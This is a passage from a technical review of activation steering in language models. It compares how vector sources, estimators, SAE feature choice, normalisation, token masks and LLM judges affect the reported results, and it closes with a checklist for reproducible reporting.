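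Keeping the best of many settings inflates every score, so Ye and colleagues also chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another. The gap between the best and worst sources shrank by only 2 to 3 percentage points in each model, to between 20 and 29 points.

Their explanation is that the most useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour, which they call an execution-boundary state. At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the instruction and is about to generate its answer. Once the answer is complete, the activations reflect what the model has written, which may be less useful for making it write something similar again.

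One experiment used prompts that stop just before the target word. For "dog", a prompt might contain an instruction to write about dogs, three example answers that mention dogs, and a new answer that breaks off after "I feel less stressed with my". Vectors from the last token of these prompts had the highest average success on all three models: 39% on Llama, 64% on Qwen and 63% on Gemma. Averaging over all the tokens of the same prompts reduced this to 30%, 53% and 55%. Only the token positions changed in this comparison, so it is good evidence that position matters.

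Another test used tasks such as giving a word's antonym. Vectors read before the answer worked far better than vectors read from text that contained the answer. But the vectors read before the answer came from the last token, while the others were averaged over all tokens, so the averaging could explain part of the difference.

The best place to read a steering vector from depends on the behaviour. With mean-difference vectors on Gemma, reading the last token of the prompt gave an average score of 0.767, compared with 0.637 when the text also included the answer. Most of this gap comes from refusal, where success fell from 54% to 4%. Refusal is a single target with 80 test questions, but it counts for a quarter of the average. Without it, the averages are 0.843 and 0.836. For mentioning objects, reading after the answer worked better, with 85% success compared with 71%. A toolkit with one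 fixed default will therefore put some behaviours at a disadvantage.

### Tail subtraction

An execution-boundary state also contains information that has nothing to do with the target, such as the chat format and the topic of the last question. Tail subtraction removes much of this. For the dog example, the code runs the model twice, first on the full prompt and then on the "tail", which is only the final question and the unfinished answer. It then subtracts one activation from the other:

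$$\tilde h = h_{\text{full}} - h_{\text{tail}}$$

Both prompts end with the same words, so the difference mostly reflects the instruction and examples before them. Ye and colleagues found that the full and tail activations were often similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 in Qwen, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.55 in Llama.

They compared the new vectors with vectors from positive prompts alone and vectors that subtract activations from matched neutral prompts:

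| Model and estimator | Positive prompts only | Neutral prompts subtracted | Tail subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, mean | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Gemma, PCA | 0.613 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Llama, mean | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Llama, PCA | 0.226 | 0.475 | 0.590 |
| Qwen, mean | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |
| Qwen, PCA | 0.517 | 0.650 | 0.770 |

On Gemma, PCA's advantage over the mean depends on the source activations. PCA leads by 17 percentage points after subtracting neutral prompts, but the two are equal after tail subtraction.

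### The estimator: mean, principal component or classifier

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found the opposite, with the mean difference far ahead of PCA. They tested seven behaviours from the CAA experiments on the 7B Llama chat model and applied every method at layer 13. They used validation questions to pick each method's steering factor, between 0.5 and 3. The table shows the probability of the target answer on multiple-choice questions, in percent, averaged over the seven behaviours. Steering towards the behaviour should raise this probability, and steering away should lower it.

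| Estimator | Length of vector | Steered towards | Steered away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | As calculated | 71.1 | 22.6 |
| PCA of differences | 1 | 53.0 | 41.5 |
| PCA of all activations | 1 | 53.0 | 44.8 |
| Classifier direction | Standard deviation along the direction | 56.2 | 33.1 |

Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is optimal in one sense. Let *d* be the difference between the positive and negative activations in a pair. The average squared error left after adding a vector *v* to the negative activation is

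$$E\lVert d-v\rVert^2 = E\lVert d-\bar d\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar d-v\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on *v*, and the second is zero when *v* is the mean difference. But this measures how close the activations get to their targets, which isn't necessarily how well the model behaves. Each method's factor also came from a search, so the experiment usually added a multiple of the mean difference rather than the exact vector in the proof.

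The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a vector's direction from that of its length. With a maximum factor of 3, a PCA vector of length 1 could never change an activation by more than 3 units, while the mean difference had no such limit. For refusal, the average probability of the target answer was 64.5% when PCA steered towards it and 63.0% when it steered away, so the vector had little effect. The direction may have been wrong, or the push too weak. Im and Li's plots for corrigibility suggest that the direction was at least partly responsible, since the PCA direction didn't separate positive from negative activations. But the classifier's direction was similar to the mean difference and its vector was much shorter, so its lower scores may be mostly due to its length. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length before trying the factors would settle this.

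Vector length could also explain a side effect, since a shorter vector steers the model less strongly and is less likely to overshoot. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 points, while the classifier raised it by 1 to 12 points, and both patterns held for all seven behaviours.

The ranking also changed with the type of question. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how well the answers matched the behaviour. The classifier beat the mean difference on three of the seven behaviours, including corrigibility, where the rating gap between positive and negative steering was 7.6 points for the classifier and 2.3 for the mean difference.

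Ye and colleagues chose the range of strengths separately for each estimator, which removes one possible handicap for PCA. On Gemma, PCA of differences did better than the mean difference on three of the six sources in the first table, worse on two and the same on one. Ye and colleagues also used different models, targets and training prompts from Im and Li, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. Together, these results don't support a general rule that the mean difference is best.

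Toolkits use the name "PCA" for different methods. *SteeringSafety* (2025) applies PCA to all the activations together, while in SteerScope, Yang and colleagues apply it only to the positive examples. Both use the name "LAT" for the version based on differences. PCA also doesn't determine the vector's sign, since *v* and −*v* explain the same amount of variation, so code that doesn't check the sign may steer away from the target. In EasySteer, Xu and colleagues project the positive and negative examples onto the vector and reverse it if the negative examples have the higher average.

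The mean difference is the direction along which the two groups' averages are furthest apart, but a classifier may separate the groups better by avoiding directions in which each group varies a lot. Some papers, such as *Selective Steering* (2026), nevertheless describe the mean difference as the direction that best separates the groups. To check whether this matters for predicting which datasets are hard to steer, Braun trained linear classifiers on 500 positive and 500 negative activations from each of 36 datasets. Datasets that separated well along the mean difference also tended to separate well along the direction from logistic regression. Adding the CAA vector moved the negative activations onto the positive ones along the classifier's direction too. This suggests that a poor choice of direction isn't the main reason some datasets are hard to steer with CAA, although Braun measured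 separation here and not the effect of steering with the classifier's direction.

### Choosing an SAE feature

To steer with an SAE, a researcher has to choose a feature. Benchmarks usually choose one whose label matches the concept, and the label typically describes the text that activates the feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this often selects features that detect a concept but don't make the model express it.

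One example is a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that responds strongly to the word "primary". Steering strongly with this feature made the model repeat "school", as though continuing a phrase that began with "primary". Steering with a feature in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Arad and colleagues measure this difference with an output score. They first find the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder vector most favours. Then they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthen the feature by a factor of 10. The score is the increase in

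$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where *p* is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, *r* is its rank among all possible next tokens, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 reduces *P* by only 0.4%. In practice, the score mostly measures probability. It needs one forward pass per feature and no examples of the concept.

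They tested the score on AxBench with the 9B model:

| SAE result | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from better feature selection, but their rerun, before they removed any features, accounts for 29% of the total gain at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. The strictest filter raised the rerun's score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. AxBench didn't release its test instructions, so they had to sample new ones from the same datasets. They suggest that the different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the rerun's higher scores.

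The filter also removes concepts from the average, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature at each layer. The published scores for DiffMean and the other methods cover all the concepts. If the remaining concepts are easier, these methods would also do better on them. Testing every method on the same filtered set would show how much of the SAE's improvement is due to easier concepts.

In a separate experiment, Arad and colleagues removed features with low output scores, which roughly doubled how often the model produced the expected tokens. As a control, they removed the same number of features at random, which made no significant difference. But the output score and the success measure use the same 20 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works equally well for concepts that are hard to express in a few words.

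Other evidence suggests that how well a feature detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers. AxBench tested a version called SAE-A, which chooses the feature that best distinguishes positive from negative examples. SAE-A scored 0.186 and 0.143 at the two layers, almost the same as the version that used labels. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds, across several methods and tasks, that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal. One reason may be that an SAE can split a concept among several features.

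The SAE baselines in AxBench and SteerScope therefore test an SAE together with a particular way of choosing features. A stronger baseline would consider several features for each concept, choose one using separate prompts and report results for every concept. Ye and colleagues come closer to this by testing features that are active across all the source prompts and keeping the best one. With the best source, their SAE vectors had a success rate of 0.702 on Gemma, not far below the rate for the mean difference. This rate is optimistic, though, because they chose the feature by its performance in the same experiment.

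How a program applies the feature can also matter. In the general procedure of Arad and colleagues, the SAE encodes the activation, strengthens one feature and decodes the result. This replaces the original activation *x* with *x̂* + *u*, where *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of *x* and *u* is the scaled feature direction. Ye and colleagues add the feature direction to the original activation, which gives *x* + *u*. Using *x̂* instead of *x* introduces the reconstruction error, *x̂* − *x*, so the procedure of Arad and colleagues changes the model's activations even when the steering strength is zero.

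### Vector length and the steering factor

Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for positive examples and (1, 0) for negative examples. The mean-difference vector is

$$v = (3,1)-(1,0) = (2,1), \qquad \lVert v\rVert = \sqrt{2^2+1^2} \approx 2.24$$

With a steering factor of 1, a program that uses this vector directly adds (2, 1). A program that first scales it to unit length adds only (0.89, 0.45). The two interventions have the same direction, data and factor, but one is more than twice as strong as the other. To match the first program, the second would need a factor of 2.24. In general,

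$$\alpha_{\text{unit}} = \alpha_{\text{raw}}\lVert v\rVert$$

The original CAA work scales the vectors for all its behaviours to the same length, and *SteeringSafety* always uses unit length. In AI Steerability 360, Miehling and colleagues make normalization an option called `normalize_vector`. The factors that multiply these vectors can't be compared across sources unless the vectors' lengths are known.

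Normalising a single vector doesn't matter if the researcher can try any factor, because both versions allow the same interventions. It matters when the choice of factors is limited. In this example, factors from 0.5 to 3 would produce changes of length 1.1 to 6.7 with the original vector, but only 0.5 to 3 with the unit vector. If the best length is 5, the researcher would miss it with the unit vector.

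Normalisation also matters when several concepts share one factor. Suppose another concept has the vector (0.4, 0.2), which is a fifth as long. Without normalisation, the same factor changes the activations a fifth as much for this concept, whereas normalising makes the changes equal in size. Neither choice is always fairer, because a short vector might mean that the examples differ only slightly or that the pairs disagree about the direction.

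Some code also controls the activation's magnitude. IBM's documentation for conditional steering describes an option, off by default, that keeps the hidden state's magnitude the same. If a program adds the vector and then rescales the result to the activation's original magnitude, doubling the factor no longer doubles the change. A paper that uses such an option needs to give the full formula along with the factor.

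### Layer, location and number of dimensions

Im and Li also varied where in the model they read and applied the mean difference, testing four locations within each layer: the output of the attention block, the residual stream after adding that output, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream at the end of the layer. Steering generally worked best at the end of middle layers, such as layer 13, and less well in later layers.

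One reason may be that a single block's output contains only what that block adds, so a vector taken from it may miss much of what distinguishes the positive examples. The vector may also be shorter, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of location from the effect of strength. The experiment covers only one fairly small model, so layer 13 is a reasonable starting point for that model but not a general recommendation.

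A layer number can be ambiguous. *SteeringSafety* records the input to each layer, while many libraries hook the output. If both count layers the same way, the input to layer 14 is the output of layer 13.

Most methods change every dimension of an activation. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing fewer would work better. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the unsteered 7B Llama 2 Chat model answered 70.5% correctly. Steering important attention heads with inference-time intervention raised this to 71.6%, and a newer method called SADI reached 73.7%. They then steered individual dimensions of one attention head's output in layer 27. Steering some dimensions lowered accuracy, but steering a single one raised it to 74.5%.

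Steering a whole head can therefore combine helpful changes with harmful ones. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the best dimension was chosen from a sweep of about 32. Feng and colleagues built AUSteer on this finding. It did well in their own experiments but showed no benefit on the 9B model in SteerScope, where the task was to express a concept.

### Which tokens receive the vector

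A token mask is a convenient way to describe where steering acts:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha m_t v$$

At each position *t*, the mask *mₜ* is 1 if the program adds the vector and 0 if it doesn't. The original CAA method sets the mask to 1 only after the user's prompt. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the vector also changes the activations at the prompt's positions. Every later token can attend to these changed activations, so the prompt influences the response differently throughout generation.

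AI Steerability 360's CAA example sets `token_scope="all"`, which seems to depart from the original rule. Miehling and colleagues explain most of the example's other settings but don't define this one. They do give the location of the code, `algorithms/state_control/caa/control.py`, where users can check the definition for their installed version.

Users can also test the setting directly by running the same prompt with and without steering and recording the output of layer 15, the layer in the example, at a token in the middle of the user's question. If "all" includes the prompt, the two activations will differ by the factor times the vector, apart from rounding. If they are the same, the program steers only later tokens.

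Where a program draws the boundary between prompt and response also affects what steering can change. The last token of the prompt is often part of a marker that opens the assistant's turn. A program that counts this marker as part of the response can change the response's first word, while one that steers only newly generated tokens can't.

Neither Im and Li nor Ye and colleagues measure how much this choice matters. A simple experiment would compare the two masks with the same vector, trying several factors for each, since steering more tokens may require a smaller factor. Users could run a similar comparison with the conditional steering method in AI Steerability 360 by changing one setting. That setting, on by default, enables steering during the first forward pass, when the model normally reads the prompt.

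### The judge

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of the judge by scoring the responses again with Gemma 3 27B instead of Qwen 2.5 14B, using the same criterion. These are the results for Llama:

| Source of the vector | Qwen judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, average over tokens | 0.119 | 0.589 |
| Prompt only, last token | 0.336 | 0.797 |
| Instruction and unfinished answer, last token | 0.338 | 0.879 |
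| Instruction, examples and unfinished answer, last token | 0.389 | 0.862 |

The second judge was much more lenient. The worst source scored five times as high but remained last, and the top two switched places. Rankings with large gaps can stay the same under a different judge, but success rates from different judges aren't comparable. The paper doesn't specify whether the best layers and strengths were chosen again with the new judge. If they were, that could explain some of the increase.

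Annotators agreed with the Qwen judge on 348 of 400 responses, or 87%. Agreement was highest for mentioning objects, at 92%, and lowest for refusal, at 82%. Ye and colleagues don't report agreement for the Gemma judge, so we can't tell which set of success rates is closer to human judgement.

### Chat template, decoding, precision and engine

The main steering experiments in this section don't isolate the effects of the chat template, decoding, numerical precision or inference engine. Other researchers may have tested these effects, and two results from knowledge editing suggest that the chat template and decoding deserve attention.

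A chat template adds markers for the user's and assistant's turns. If the code reads the last token of a prompt, the template determines whether that token is, for example, the question mark at the end of the user's question or a line break after the assistant's marker. In the ROME experiments, removing the special marker at the start of Llama 2's input caused some edits to destroy the model. *SteeringSafety* supports several prompt formats for computing vectors, so a controlled test for steering should be fairly easy. The experimenter would need to change the template separately for computing the vector and for generating responses, because the two changes could have different effects.

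A higher limit on output length gives a steered model more chances to show a behaviour or make a mistake. Arad and colleagues generate up to 20 tokens in their main steering experiment, AxBench generates up to 128, and the CAA example in AI Steerability 360 allows 500. A concept may be missing from the first 20 tokens but appear later, and a response that starts well may become repetitive. For edited models, most success rates fell sharply once the model had to stop on its own. To test the effect on steering, researchers could generate one long response, score its first 20, 128 and 500 tokens, and then repeat this with sampling.

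Numerical precision could matter when the steering vector is small compared with the activation. Between 64 and 128, the common bfloat16 format can represent only multiples of 0.5. If one coordinate of the activation is 100 and the vector adds 0.2, the result rounds back to 100, whereas 32-bit precision would preserve the change. Most coordinates are much smaller than 100, so the average effect may well be minor, but small differences can change which token the model picks.

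A different inference engine may apply the hook at a slightly different point or perform operations in another order. The speed comparison in the EasySteer paper added a vector of zeros, so it couldn't detect differences in steering. A useful test would run the same nonzero vector in Transformers and vLLM and compare the activations first, then the next-token probabilities. Comparing only the final text would make the cause hard to find, because a single different token can change everything after it.

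### What a report needs to state

Another group needs to know the choices above to reproduce a steering result. The table lists them, along with what Miehling and colleagues provide for their CAA example. Their paper introduces a toolkit and points to a notebook with the full experiment, so it didn't need to include every detail. Still, the gaps show what readers would miss if they relied on a paper alone.

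| Setting | What to state | In the paper's CAA example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Checkpoint, revision and precision | Checkpoint only |
| Software | Versions of the toolkit and engine | Transformers 4; no toolkit version |
| Training data | The examples, their number and how they are paired | Sycophancy pairs, without the number |
| Prompt format | Chat template and system prompt | Not stated |
| Activations | Layer, location within the layer and tokens read | Last token; location in the layer not stated |
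| Estimator | Formula, any centring or sign rule, and random seed | Mean difference |
| SAE feature, if used | SAE version, feature number and selection rule | Not applicable |
| Vector length | Length before and after any normalisation | Default setting, without the length |
| Intervention | Layer, tokens, factor and full formula | Layer 15, "all" tokens, factor −10 |
| Tuning | Every value tried and the data used to choose | Not stated |
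| Test data | The exact prompts | Part of one prompt |
| Decoding | Sampling settings, maximum length and stopping rule | No sampling, up to 500 tokens |
| Scoring | Judge version and prompt, or the code for a rule | No score; excerpts from two responses |
| Baselines | Exact prompts and how much tuning each baseline received | Unsteered response |

Results should also include the spread across inputs. Tan and colleagues found that earlier work on steering vectors didn't study this variation and often lacked error bars, which made its claims look stronger than they were. Publishing the score for every test prompt would let readers calculate the spread and see how often steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

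Files can replace much of this description. The most useful are the steering vector, the settings, the test prompts and the responses. A small test case would also help, with the token IDs for one prompt, the activation before and after steering, and the first 20 tokens generated without sampling. Another group could run this case before repeating the full experiment. If the token IDs differ, the problem is in the prompt format. If only the steered activation differs, the group can look for a mistake in the layer, the mask or the length of the vector.
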